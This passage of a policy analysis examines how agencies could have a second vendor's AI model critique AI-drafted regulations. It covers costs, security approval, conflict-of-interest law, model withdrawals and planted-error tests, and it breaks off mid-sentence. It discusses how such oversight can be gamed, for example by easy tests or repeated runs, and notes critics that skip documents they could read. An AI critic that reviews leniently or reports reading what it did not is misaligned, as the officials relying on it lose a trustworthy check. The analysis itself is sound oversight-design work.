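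British departments all submit their assessments to the same committee, which failed about one in seven of the Department for Transport's first submissions, half of the Home Office's and 60% of the housing ministry's. Some departments submitted only a handful of assessments, so the exact rates don't mean much, but the gap is wide. It also suggests that a department's own staff, deadlines and habits affect its first drafts more than the expectation of review does.

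A department can also make the review pointless by submitting late. Parliament passed emergency legislation on the steel industry in a single day in April 2025, but the Department for Business and Trade, which sponsors the committee, was late in submitting the impact assessment. The committee did not finish reviewing it until December, and before that could only publish a statement about the delay (Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025)).

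### Reviewers of military and spacecraft software

The clearest claim that review makes drafters more careful comes from the US Air Force. In the early 1990s, its representatives told the National Research Council that independent reviewers had caught software errors that everyone else would have missed. They also believed that the "mere presence" of a capable review team gave developers a strong incentive to work well. They had long experience but no comparison with similar unreviewed projects.

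NASA has also found that reviewers with new tools and a fresh perspective can find serious problems that the developers missed, and on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station some issues came to light long after the software went into use (NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*). Development teams are often hundreds of times larger than review teams, so reviewers have to choose the riskiest parts to examine. On the Shuttle, one review contractor, Intermetrics, focused on the software for ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only when the programme identified a pressing issue.

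An AI critic could read all 200 pages of a regulation, but the people who check its findings would still have to choose what to check. NASA's approach suggests starting with the sections where a mistake would do the most harm.

The value of NASA's reviewers is hard to judge because the Shuttle's development contractors also had internal review teams, which makes it difficult to credit any one group with a safe flight. The National Research Council warned against judging reviewers only by the number of problems they report, because it thought their greatest value was the constant feedback they gave developers during the work.

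An early study, *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984), compared two medium-sized NASA flight dynamics projects that used independent reviewers with two similar earlier projects, and found that the review improved neither the development process nor the software. Four projects are too few to settle the question, and flight dynamics software on the ground is less dangerous than a Shuttle's flight software, so there may have been fewer serious faults worth finding. Still, the result is a reminder that a separate review can cost money without achieving anything.

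### Reviewers who are told to disagree

The Board's members form their own opinion of a draft and may well like it. A model instructed to list faults has a role closer to that of a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against a plan whatever they think of it.

Assigned criticism seems to be better than none. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of laboratory studies and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised a plan than when they received only an expert's recommendation.

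But sincere disagreement may work even better than assigned disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter to groups where someone played devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. This was true whether the devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown to the group, matched the assigned role or contradicted it.

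The experiment measured how the other people thought, not how many faults the dissenter found, so it is limited as evidence about critics in an office. If a critic points out that section 14 gives small firms 60 days and the preamble gives them 180, the finding is just as good whether or not the critic is sincere. Sincerity could matter more for judgments, such as whether the agency has answered a public comment properly, because staff who know that the critic always lists faults when asked may dismiss its objection as a formality.

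It isn't clear what would count as a sincere critic model, but the nearest equivalent is probably one that an office asks to assess a draft without hinting that it wants faults. Staff might give its objections more weight, but it might also report fewer real faults. Nemeth and colleagues' results don't show which effect would be larger.

### Applying this to models

The Board's published ratings and rejection rates don't measure recall (the share of serious faults it finds) or precision (the share of its objections that are right), the two numbers an office would most want to know about a critic. So nobody can tell from them whether an AI critic that finds 40% of planted errors is better or worse than a human board.

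Human reviewers also have advantages that a second model may lack. The Board's outside experts have worked in different places from the drafters, while even models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. The Board can ask the drafters why they left something out. It also publishes its opinions once the Commission adopts a proposal, so departments have a reason to avoid the embarrassment of a bad one. They don't have that reason if an AI critic's list stays inside the agency.

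The effect of expected review on drafters is even harder to carry over to AI. A model has no reputation to protect and doesn't work late because a critic will read its draft. Telling it about the review might change its output, but an office would have to test that. The staff who prompt the model and edit its text could respond as people do elsewhere, by becoming more careful or less. The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when they expected engineers to repeat their measurements, but their pay was also at stake.

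An agency could measure how expecting a review affects its own staff's drafts. It could have a critic review every draft, but tell only half of the drafting teams, chosen at random, before they start. If the teams that were told sent in drafts with fewer faults, the difference would be the effect. People who didn't know which teams had been told would have to count the faults, rather than the critic, because teams that expect the critic may learn to avoid only the faults it can find.

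## What does a second vendor's critic cost, and what stands in the way of buying one?

Running a second vendor's critic on the 200-page regulation costs about $10 at current prices, and staff then need about 11 hours to sort its findings. A US federal agency may also need months of security and contract work before it can send the vendor anything. A small city has fewer rules to satisfy but may have no staff to sort the findings.

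### The charge for one critique

Vendors charge by the token, with one price for what the model reads (input) and a higher one for what it writes (output), including any reasoning before the answer:

$$\text{charge} = \frac{\text{input tokens} \times p_{in} + \text{output tokens} \times p_{out}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here p<sub>in</sub> and p<sub>out</sub> are the prices per million tokens. At 500 words a page, the regulation has 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens. Suppose the statute, the existing regulations, the cost data and some of the public comments bring the input to 750,000 tokens, and the critic writes 50,000. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and, for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI price table.

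| Critic | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Draft alone | Draft and supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $3.80 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $3.04 | $8.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.76 | $2.00 |

The 750,000 tokens would fit in one request to GPT-6 Astra, which accepts up to 1,050,000. But if the rule attracted 5,000 comments of 500 words each, the comments alone would come to about 3.3 million tokens. The critic would have to read them in batches, which would cost about $33. A critic that works in many steps, looking up statutes and rereading sections, might use 20 times as many tokens as a single pass through those first 750,000 tokens, but it would still cost only about $200.

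### The cost of checking the findings

The staff time needed to check the critic's findings costs far more. The best critic in Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 with the original request, found 38.4% of the planted errors, and 28.6% of its findings matched a planted error. If a critic did as well on a regulation with 50 faults, it would return about 67 findings, of which 19 would be real faults. Checking all 67 at ten minutes each would take about 11 hours, or about $1,100 if staff time costs the agency $100 an hour.

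These figures are only illustrative, because none of Song's texts was a regulation and some of the "false" findings may have been real faults. If a quarter of those 48 findings were real, the same 11 hours would yield 31 faults instead of 19.

Saving money on the model makes little sense, because checking a single false finding costs about $17 in staff time, more than an entire critique with GPT-6 Astra. A critic that found the same 19 faults with 50% precision would return only 38 findings and save staff nearly five hours.

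Staff could instead check only the findings that the critic labels major or critical. If the critic used those labels as Song's outside critics did, staff would check about 40 findings in under seven hours, but they would never see about six of the 19 real faults.

The office would also have to check findings if it used a fresh session of the drafting model, so only part of this cost comes from adding a second vendor. A critic with the recall and precision of Claude's fresh sessions would return about 43 findings, 14 of them real. Checking the second vendor's findings would therefore take about four more hours and yield five or six more faults, at roughly $70 of staff time per extra fault. That seems cheap for catching a fault in a regulation, although the difference in performance may be due to chance. Song's records include token counts only for the Gemini reviews, so the full cost per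 error can't be calculated from them.

### What an office pays before the first critique

To use a second vendor's critic, an agency has to complete a security review, connect the critic to its document systems, train staff and manage another contract. It also has to test the critic and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies make such tests part of procurement and record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they validated it.

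These costs hardly depend on how many drafts the agency reviews, so the cost of each review is roughly

$$\text{cost per draft} = \frac{F}{n} + \text{model charge} + \text{staff time}$$

where F is the fixed cost per year and n is the number of drafts. Suppose F is $200,000, about the cost of one full-time specialist. An agency that reviews ten regulations a year would pay about $21,000 for each, nearly all of it fixed cost. With 200 long drafts a year, the cost would fall to about $2,100 each, and checking findings would become the largest part. Small agencies therefore gain the most from sharing a contract.

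### Security approval

A US agency usually needs two approvals before it can use a company's cloud service. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services, certifies the service, and the agency then issues its own "authorization to operate". FedRAMP changed its terminology in 2026 partly because people confused the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

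The new rules have four certification classes, from A for entry-level services to D for the most sensitive uses. Classes B and C are comparable to the old "low" and "moderate" levels. An unpublished regulation often contains "controlled unclassified information", such as companies' trade secrets, which federal rules require to have at least moderate protection. The drafting model and the critic would both need roughly Class C to handle such a draft.

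FedRAMP has also opened a faster route to certification, called 20x. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that, in early November, ChatGPT had a Class C certificate from the pilot phase and Gemini for Government had a Class B. Perplexity, an AI search company, had the first Class C certificate issued under the full new rules. Some Anthropic products were among nearly 100 that had started the process. An older route remains open, and agencies can also use some models through an already approved cloud platform.

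A second certified vendor may not use a different developer's model. Perplexity sells products that run on other companies' models, and the one Microsoft compared with Critique ran on Claude Opus 4.6. An agency that drafts with Claude and buys Perplexity as its critic should ask which model will review its drafts.

The agency's own authorization can take months. *Buy SI*, a buying guide from the General Services Administration (GSA), which makes purchases for much of the federal government, advises agencies to build on authorizations that other agencies have issued. (GSA now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".) The May 2026 preview of FedRAMP's rules would also limit duplicate work. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency may not add its own security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

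The security reviews have their own independence problem. Dudley (2026) points out in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that cloud companies pay the assessors who check their security claims. Gujarat's factories used to pay their pollution auditors the same way. A certificate also covers only security, so a certified critic may still be bad at finding faults.

### Sending an unpublished draft to another company

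Each new vendor that receives a draft adds another place it could leak from. An early copy of a drug-pricing rule, for example, could be worth a great deal to a trader. The law also limits the sharing of some information, such as tax records or bids from companies competing for a contract. Classified drafts have to stay on classified networks, where far fewer models are available, so an office may have no second developer to choose from.

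Even an ordinary draft can conflict with a vendor's standard terms. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days so that it can monitor them for misuse. It is preparing a version that monitors data stored in the customer's own systems, and until then eligible customers can have their data deleted immediately. An office whose rules forbid any storage by a vendor would have to arrange immediate deletion before sending the regulation.

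Misuse safeguards can also change which model does the review. If Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable Claude model may answer instead. An office that asked Fable to criticise a regulation on pathogen laboratories might therefore receive a weaker model's findings on the most technical sections. The office would have to record which model answered each request to notice the change. Anthropic has a programme that gives approved life-sciences researchers adjusted safeguards, but a regulator's lawyers might not think to apply.

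An office can make a second developer's critic easier to buy by running both models on one cloud platform. Claude Fable 5.2 is available through Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Foundry, so an agency that drafts with Gemini on Google Cloud might be able to have Claude review the text there without a separate contract with Anthropic. The agency would still depend on one vendor, which could cut off both models.

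The agency could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers. The draft would stay within the agency and no vendor could withdraw the critic, but the agency would have to supply the hardware and expertise. Procurement rules could also get in the way. GSA has drafted a standard contract clause for AI, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to the revised version, partly because they were concerned it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

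### AI tools for 47 cents

GSA negotiates government-wide discounts under a programme called OneGov. These were the main offers on its list in late November 2026:

| Product | Price | Available until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
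| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |

Near-free offers can discourage an agency from buying a second model. If it already has Gemini for 47 cents, even a few thousand dollars for another company's critic may look extravagant, and the easiest choice is to have Gemini check its own drafts.

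But the same offers make a second vendor very cheap. A federal agency could buy Gemini, Grok and Perplexity together for $1.14, so for the next few months the licence fee is hardly a reason to use only one. The agency should still test each product as a critic first. In Carvão and colleagues' study, for example, Grok tended to concentrate on one aspect of each policy.

These prices may change before an agency finishes the work they are meant to support. Google's 47-cent deal expired on 15 November, and the company then extended it again (Will (2026), *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). OpenAI has already replaced its flat fee with charges based on use (Robles (2026), *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). A major regulation can take more than a year to write, so an agency might start with a drafting model for 47 cents and end up paying a price it did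 not plan for.

By then, switching may be expensive because staff will have written instructions for the first vendor's tool and connected it to their files. Dudley compares the AI offers with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that such gifts have a cost later. A second vendor's critic offers some protection if the first vendor raises its prices, because the agency already has a working contract and some experience with another company.

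### The White House memoranda on buying AI

The White House budget office set the general policy in two memoranda issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. GSA's buying guide still cited both in late November 2026.

M-25-22 tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor. It suggests protections such as portable data and models, transfer of the knowledge needed to run the system, and clear licences and prices. Contracts must also bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. Such data includes unpublished regulations, and the ban applies to the critic's vendor as well as the drafting model's.

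These protections make it easier to replace one vendor with another, but an office that wants an independent critic needs two vendors at the same time. The memorandum doesn't require this. An agency could have excellent exit terms with OpenAI and still use GPT to review every draft GPT writes.

The policy is more useful for letting an agency keep ownership of its instructions, its planted-error tests and its record of past findings. The agency can then give another vendor's critic the same test and compare the two critics. If this material exists only in the first vendor's product, the agency has to recreate it before it can make that comparison.

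### When a vendor's critic reviews its own model's draft

US procurement law has long had rules, in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases, for a contractor that might have to judge its own work. A contractor has an "organizational conflict of interest" if its other activities or relationships could prevent it from giving the government impartial advice, or might impair its objectivity. The contracting officer must avoid, neutralise or reduce a significant conflict before awarding the contract, but the head of the agency can waive the rule.

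Decisions in contract disputes have divided these conflicts into three kinds. The relevant one here is "impaired objectivity". GAO, which also hears companies' protests against contract awards, described it in *Aetna Government Health Plans* (1995) as a case where a firm's work under one government contract could involve evaluating itself, for example by assessing its own performance under another contract. The other two are unequal access to information and biased ground rules, where a contractor helps set the terms of a competition it might enter.

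A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) would have written the three categories into the FAR and moved these rules to part 3. The government then began a wider overhaul of the FAR, and the overhauled part 3 did not include the change. The FAR council said it would issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. In June 2026 the council formally proposed a new part 3, which covers individuals' personal conflicts of interest (Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process*). The rules on conflicted companies therefore still appear to be in subpart 9.5.

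Whether the rule would cover a critic depends on what the agency buys. Suppose the agency pays OpenAI to review regulations and deliver its assessment, and GPT wrote the drafts under another contract. OpenAI would be judging its own product's work, and could lose the drafting contract if its assessment was unfavorable. That seems close to the situation GAO described.

The case is much weaker if the agency licenses GPT as a general tool and its own staff run the critique. OpenAI could argue that it supplied software, not advice, that the draft is the agency's work, and that the agency wrote the critic's instructions. The contract may not be with OpenAI, because GSA's list directs buyers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to a reseller. Microsoft's Critique, in which Claude reviews a report by GPT, is harder to classify because Microsoft sells both the drafting and the review and has a commercial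 interest in the result, but trained neither model.

If a contracting officer ignored the problem, a rival that lost the contract for the critic could protest to GAO. It would need "hard facts" showing a conflict, not just suspicion. The experiments on self-preference might provide some, especially if they had tested the same model on similar documents. However, they concern the model's tendencies rather than the contractor's interests, which are what the rule covers.

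Contractors with an impaired-objectivity problem often hand the evaluation to a subcontractor that works separately from them. The same remedy would suit a critic well, and would mean using a model from another company. Separating two teams inside the drafting model's vendor would achieve less, because both teams might use the same weights.

The rule also misses conflicts that matter for catching errors. Two unrelated vendors could sell an agency the same model under different names, one for drafting and one for criticism. This could satisfy the conflict rules because neither vendor would be judging its own performance, but the critic would miss the same errors as the drafter. An agency that wants a different model has to ask for one in the contract.

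### Several developers on one platform

A shared platform can spare agencies much of this work. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so that federal agencies could test and compare several developers' models. The first models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and GSA had considered up to six other firms, including Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI (Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025)).

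Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, says USAi saves agencies months because GSA does the "boring work" of buying and testing (Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He also wants to stop agencies from running separate small pilots to solve the same problems. USAi was free for its first year, but since September agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use.

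An agency could draft the 200-page regulation with one developer's model on USAi and criticise it with another's, without a second contract. It could also plant the same errors in a few old regulations and use them to compare every available model as a critic. The fixed cost per draft would fall, which matters most to an agency that writes ten regulations a year.

USAi doesn't solve any of the problems with who operates the critic. If the drafting office holds the only USAi account, it still controls the review, so a reviewing office needs its own account and records that the drafters can't change.

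USAi also creates a new dependence on GSA. A GSA official told FedScoop that GSA would be a "curator of sorts", deciding which models to offer. If GSA removed a developer, all the agencies using that developer's model as a critic could lose it on the same day. A USAi outage would stop both the drafting model and the critic. An agency could keep a direct contract with one other vendor as a backup, but it would lose some of its savings.

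### When a model disappears

The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Claude Fable 5 appears to have been one of them, since Anthropic posted notices that customers had lost access to it and later that they had regained it.

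At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6. An office that had planned to use it as a critic might have had to wait or use an older model.

A 19-day withdrawal is about 5% of a year, but the official with the 200-page regulation has only two days. If the critic becomes unavailable on the first day, the official can delay the signature, sign without a review or use another critic. Using another critic is safe only if the office has already tested and approved it, because nobody will have time to plant errors and measure recall that week.

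Suppose an office has two approved critics, each unavailable 5% of the time. If their interruptions were unrelated, both would be unavailable only 0.25% of the time, or about one day a year. That figure is too low because a single government order could cover several companies. A rule that applied to every model above a certain capability might make the best critics from all American developers unavailable at once.

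An older or smaller model may therefore be the best backup. It would probably find fewer faults, but restrictions aimed at the most advanced models would be less likely to affect it. A fresh session of the drafting model could also work if that model is still available. In either case, the official should know that the usual critic did not review the draft.

### Buying from outside the United States

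Governments outside the United States may find it easier to buy a second critic but harder to guarantee its supply. Britain, for example, has no close equivalent of FedRAMP, so departments assess cloud services themselves using the National Cyber Security Centre's principles. They can buy many services without running a full competition each time through G-Cloud, a catalogue of suppliers that have already agreed to standard terms. Humphrey, the government's set of AI tools for civil servants, has used OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that the government bought as needed through existing cloud contracts.

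A British department with such contracts could therefore probably add a critic from another developer quite quickly. It would still have to decide whether it could send the draft to that company. Most policy work is classified OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three security classifications, but some of it, such as a tax change before the Budget, needs extra care.

British procurement law would not deal with a vendor that checks its own draft either. The Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to identify and reduce conflicts of interest, but it is mainly concerned with people who influence a purchase, such as an official with shares in the company that wins the critic contract. It seems much less suited to a vendor whose critic, after the purchase, is lenient with drafts from the vendor's own model.

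The June withdrawal is a bigger worry for foreign buyers than for American ones. A British department that drafts with GPT and reviews with Claude has two vendors and two developers, but both developers are subject to US export controls, so one US government decision could cut off both the drafting model and the critic. The department may want a European model or one with published weights in reserve, even if it is a weaker critic.

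### A city with one account

A city like Kingsland would pay very little for the model. A ten-page ordinance has about 5,000 words, and the relevant parts of the city code and state law might bring the input to 110,000 tokens. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a 10,000-token critique, it would cost $1.28. If the ordinance had five faults, and recall and precision were the same as before, the city would get about seven findings, two of them real, and need a little over an hour to check them.

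Local governments can use GSA's discounts on ChatGPT and Claude, but not the near-free offers or USAi. The Claude agreement has no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. With a minimum, a city that reviews only a dozen ordinances a year would pay mostly for capacity it didn't use.

FedRAMP doesn't bind a city, and confidentiality is often less of a problem because a proposed ordinance becomes public before the council votes. The city attorney could put the draft into a second company's model without revealing much. Personnel files, police records and legal advice are more sensitive, and staff should keep them out of free consumer accounts.

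The city is mainly short of staff. If one manager prompts the drafting model, runs the critic and checks the findings, a second subscription does little to separate those jobs. The manager may also be unable to tell which of the seven findings are right, particularly on state zoning law. Several cities could share a critic and pay a lawyer at the county or a state association of cities to check its findings. At an hour or so per ordinance, one lawyer could serve a good number of small councils.

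## How could an independence requirement be written and tested?

An independence requirement could specify what kind of critic an office must use, make the office disclose how it ran the review, or set a minimum test score for the critic. Only the test score measures whether the critic finds errors that the drafting model would miss, though an office can game that too. No government appears to have adopted any of these requirements for AI-written official text, and there is a serious argument that none should.

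### Three ways to write the rule

| Form | Possible wording | How to comply on paper | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A model from a different vendor must review the draft | Buy the cheapest outside model and run it once | The critic is weak, or is a resold copy of the drafting model |
| Disclosure | The file must name the models, versions, instructions and operator | Attach hundreds of pages of logs on the day of signing | Nobody reads them |
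| Measured performance | The critic must find 60% of planted errors and add ten points to what the drafting model finds in two sessions | Plant easy errors, or repeat the test until the critic passes | The critic does worse on real drafts |

A rule that the critic must come from a different vendor is the easiest to enforce, because an auditor only has to look at two contracts. But it treats all outside models as equally good. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and gave models from three companies the same one-sentence instruction to referee them. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. An office that drafts with GPT-5.5 would comply equally well by choosing either of the other two.

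Disclosure gives a later auditor or court something to examine, but it must cover much more than the model's name. The Naval Postgraduate School has authors state which AI tool they used, why and how, according to Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*. For an AI critic, the disclosure of how it was used must include the full instructions, because they can affect how many errors it finds. In another part of Zubeldia and colleagues' experiment, the same Claude model with the same tools found 28.8% of the errors with the one-sentence instruction and 61.0% with long, detailed instructions.

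An accurate disclosure can also mislead. In both of those set-ups, Claude could download the papers the authors had cited, but it didn't do so with either the short or the long instructions. An office could truthfully report that its critic "had access to the statute" even if the critic never opened it. The record should therefore list the documents the critic actually read.

Even an AI reviewer's version can be hard to identify. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers and noted that some companies update a model without changing its name. The two commercial review tools in the study listed no version, so Litvak could record only the date of each run.

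A performance rule avoids these problems by testing the result, but it gives an office a reason to make the test easy. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. An office could also give the critic excellent instructions for the test and much narrower ones for real drafts, or reward a critic that reports everything. In Litvak's study, the systems that caught more errors also tended to report more findings, and one of them reported 704 on ten papers.

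An office could also cheat by repeating the test until the critic passes, just as it could rerun a critic until it passes a draft. If the pass mark is 60 out of 100 planted errors, a critic that finds 55% of such errors on average will still pass about 18% of the time by luck. Over five attempts on different sets of errors, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.82<sup>5</sup>, or about 63%. The rule should therefore make the office report every attempt.

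### Testing a critic with planted errors

The office that will run the final review, or an outside auditor, should carry out the test, which has six steps.

1. **Choose past drafts.** They should be drafts that the drafting model wrote, so that any leniency towards its own family's text affects the result. They also need to be recent or unpublished, because a critic may have seen a published regulation in training and could recognise the altered passage. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the training data of all their models ended.
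2. **Plant the errors.** They should range from subtle to obvious and include deletions as well as false statements. Zubeldia and colleagues made 12 errors for most papers but spread them over three copies, so that no copy had more than four. They also kept a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. A subject expert should confirm that each planted error really is one.
3. **Run the reviews.** The drafting model reviews each draft in two separate fresh sessions, and the candidate critic reviews it once. All three reviews get the same instructions and source documents. If the drafting model got worse instructions, the critic would seem to add more than it does.
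4. **Match findings to errors.** The people doing this should not know which model produced which finding.
5. **Count the errors** that each review found alone and that each pair found together.
6. **Repeat the test after every model update,** with new errors. Because vendors can change a model without announcing it, a short monthly check with 20 or so errors would also be sensible. The full set should stay secret, since Litvak points out that publishing a test like this ruins it for later use.

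The second session of the drafting model is there because any second review may find something new. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found that the repeats caught no additional errors, whereas a second session did help in Song's experiment. The fair question is how much more the critic adds than another session of the drafting model would:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{|D_1 \cup C| - |D_1 \cup D_2|}{N}$$

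N is the number of planted errors, D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> are the sets of errors the drafting model found in its two sessions, and C is the set the critic found. ∪ combines two sets, and the bars mean the number of errors in a set.

The test is most likely to go wrong at step 4. A model can do the matching cheaply, but, like Song's matching program, it may credit the wrong complaint. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) checked for this by giving the model judges, for each document, descriptions of six sham defects that nobody had planted. A judge that credits a review with finding one of these is probably too generous.

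Checking a small sample of the matches doesn't prove much. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second model rechecked 40 decisions from a test of AI code review and agreed with all of them. The true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of 40 would contain no disagreements. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 decisions without a disagreement. The second model could also make the same mistakes as the first, so people should recheck at least some of the matches.

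### A weaker outsider and a stronger relative

Suppose an agency drafts with a mid-sized model and plants 100 errors in its past drafts (all numbers here are invented). The drafting model reviews them in a fresh session and finds 50 of the errors. The agency then compares three options for a second review: another fresh session of the drafting model, a cheap model from another developer, and a larger model from the drafting model's own family.

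| Second review | Errors found | Already found in the first session | New errors | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting model again | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Weaker outside model | 30 | 18 | 12 | 62 |
| Stronger family member | 65 | 42 | 23 | 73 |

The outside model's gain is two points (62 − 60), which is too small to distinguish from chance, while the family member's is 13. A "different vendor" rule would make the agency use the outside model and catch 11 fewer errors than the family member would. With only 100 errors, that difference is uncertain by about nine in either direction, and by more if errors in the same draft tend to be found or missed together.

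A rule that measured independence by correlation would also select the wrong critic. The errors the drafting model found have a correlation of 0.13 with those the outside model found, and 0.40 with those found by the model from its own family. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, the drafting model and the outside model are worth 2 / (1 + 0.13), or about 1.8 independent reviewers, while the two models from the same family are worth about 1.4. But the outside model's correlation is lower partly because it finds so few errors, and a critic that picked sentences at random would have a correlation close to zero.

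The result could easily be the opposite, because an outside model that was as strong as the family member and shared fewer of the drafting model's blind spots would do better. Litvak's results are encouraging, because the best single system caught 71 of 100 planted errors while all the general-purpose models together caught 91. But this compares one model with a large group, so it doesn't show how much a single outside model would add.

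### Errors that are hard to plant

A critic that does well on planted errors may do badly on the ones drafting models make. Litvak calls this the study's most important limitation, since nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. An agency can reduce the problem by including in the test mistakes that it or a court found in its regulations after publication. Farrag did something similar with 11 software designs, each containing a defect that its developers had later corrected.

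Omissions need special attention. In Litvak's study, all seven errors that no system caught were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A regulation that omits an objection from rural hospitals has the same kind of fault.

Farrag's main experiment shows that keeping the critic too separate can make omissions harder to find. It used 47 software design documents, each with a scripted conversation in which the developer and the drafting model agreed on what to build. Farrag removed some of the agreed decisions from the documents. A fresh session of Claude Opus found 62.4% of these omissions when it had only the document, and 94.8% when it also had the conversation. For errors visible in the document itself, the conversation made almost no difference (88.4% without it and 87.5% with it).

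The critic should run in a new session but receive a list of the decisions that the draft is supposed to carry out. Requiring it to be "fully isolated from the drafting process" would be a mistake. Suppose the head of the agency decided to exempt farms under ten acres, and the drafting model left the exemption out of the regulation. A critic with only the draft and the statute could not detect the omission.

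### Tiers and exceptions

Planting errors for every letter an agency sends would be excessive, so the requirement needs tiers. NASA's *SWE-141* sets tiers for independent software reviews. Review is mandatory for the largest and most dangerous projects and for a middle category, which includes projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion and have a payload in one of the two highest risk classes. The head of a mission directorate, the part of NASA that runs a group of missions, can add other projects.

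Under NASA's *SWE-223*, a project manager who wants an exception has to explain in writing what the reduced review would leave uncovered and how the project will handle those risks. The safety office at the project's centre and then an advisory board look at the request before NASA's head of safety decides. Small projects follow the same route with a shorter justification.

Both features would suit official drafts. The triggers should be facts that the drafting office can't easily change, such as whether the document binds the public or how much money it commits. Otherwise the office might call a regulation "guidance" to avoid the review. Someone who isn't waiting for the draft should grant any exceptions.

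| Document | Minimum review | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Routine letter | The person who signs it reads it, and another office checks a random sample each month | No exception needed |
| Procurement notice | A critic that has passed the planted-error test, from any developer, with standard instructions that the drafting team can't edit | The agency's head of procurement |
| Binding regulation | A tested critic with a measured gain over the drafting model, which another office runs, plus full disclosure and a human reading of the riskiest sections | An official above the drafting office, in writing |

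A letter telling someone which form to use for a fishing licence is short enough to read, and the agency can correct a mistake with another letter. A letter that refuses someone a benefit or threatens a fine is different, even if the agency sends thousands of them. The agency could put the template for such letters through the second tier, which would cost much less than reviewing each letter.

A faulty procurement notice can do more damage. If it gives two different deadlines or leaves out a required clause, a losing company may protest and the agency may have to start again. A critic can find most of these faults by comparing the notice with the template and the rules, so a strong critic from the drafting model's own family may be good enough. A very large contract could move up to the third tier.

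The 200-page regulation needs the full review because it binds people who had no part in writing it, and correcting it later may take months. If no available critic passes the test, the agency should have people review the draft instead of quietly lowering the pass mark. A binding ordinance in a city like Kingsland would belong in the same tier, but the city manager shouldn't be able to grant the exception, though the council could in a public vote.

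### Existing and proposed rules

The closest existing text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which covers government departments that use AI to answer questions from the public or help with paperwork. Those departments must adopt suitable safeguards, such as manual review and "cross-verification across multiple models".

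This falls well short of an independence requirement. The guidelines discuss document drafting as a separate, internal use and don't mention cross-verification there. They also don't require the models to come from different developers. They tell county and lower-level governments to use, in principle, the same models as the government above them, which saves money but could leave a county with no second model unless the higher government offers more than one.

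US federal policy mostly relies on human review and general risk management. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the White House document known as M-25-21, Vought (2025) tells agencies to follow minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, in proportion to the risk, and to avoid duplicative spending. A budget office might cite the spending instruction to oppose buying a second model. The Department of the Interior (2026) recommends that staff validate AI answers against independent sources. That is good advice about evidence, but it doesn't address who does the checking.

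Several proposals would require disclosure or a human decision:

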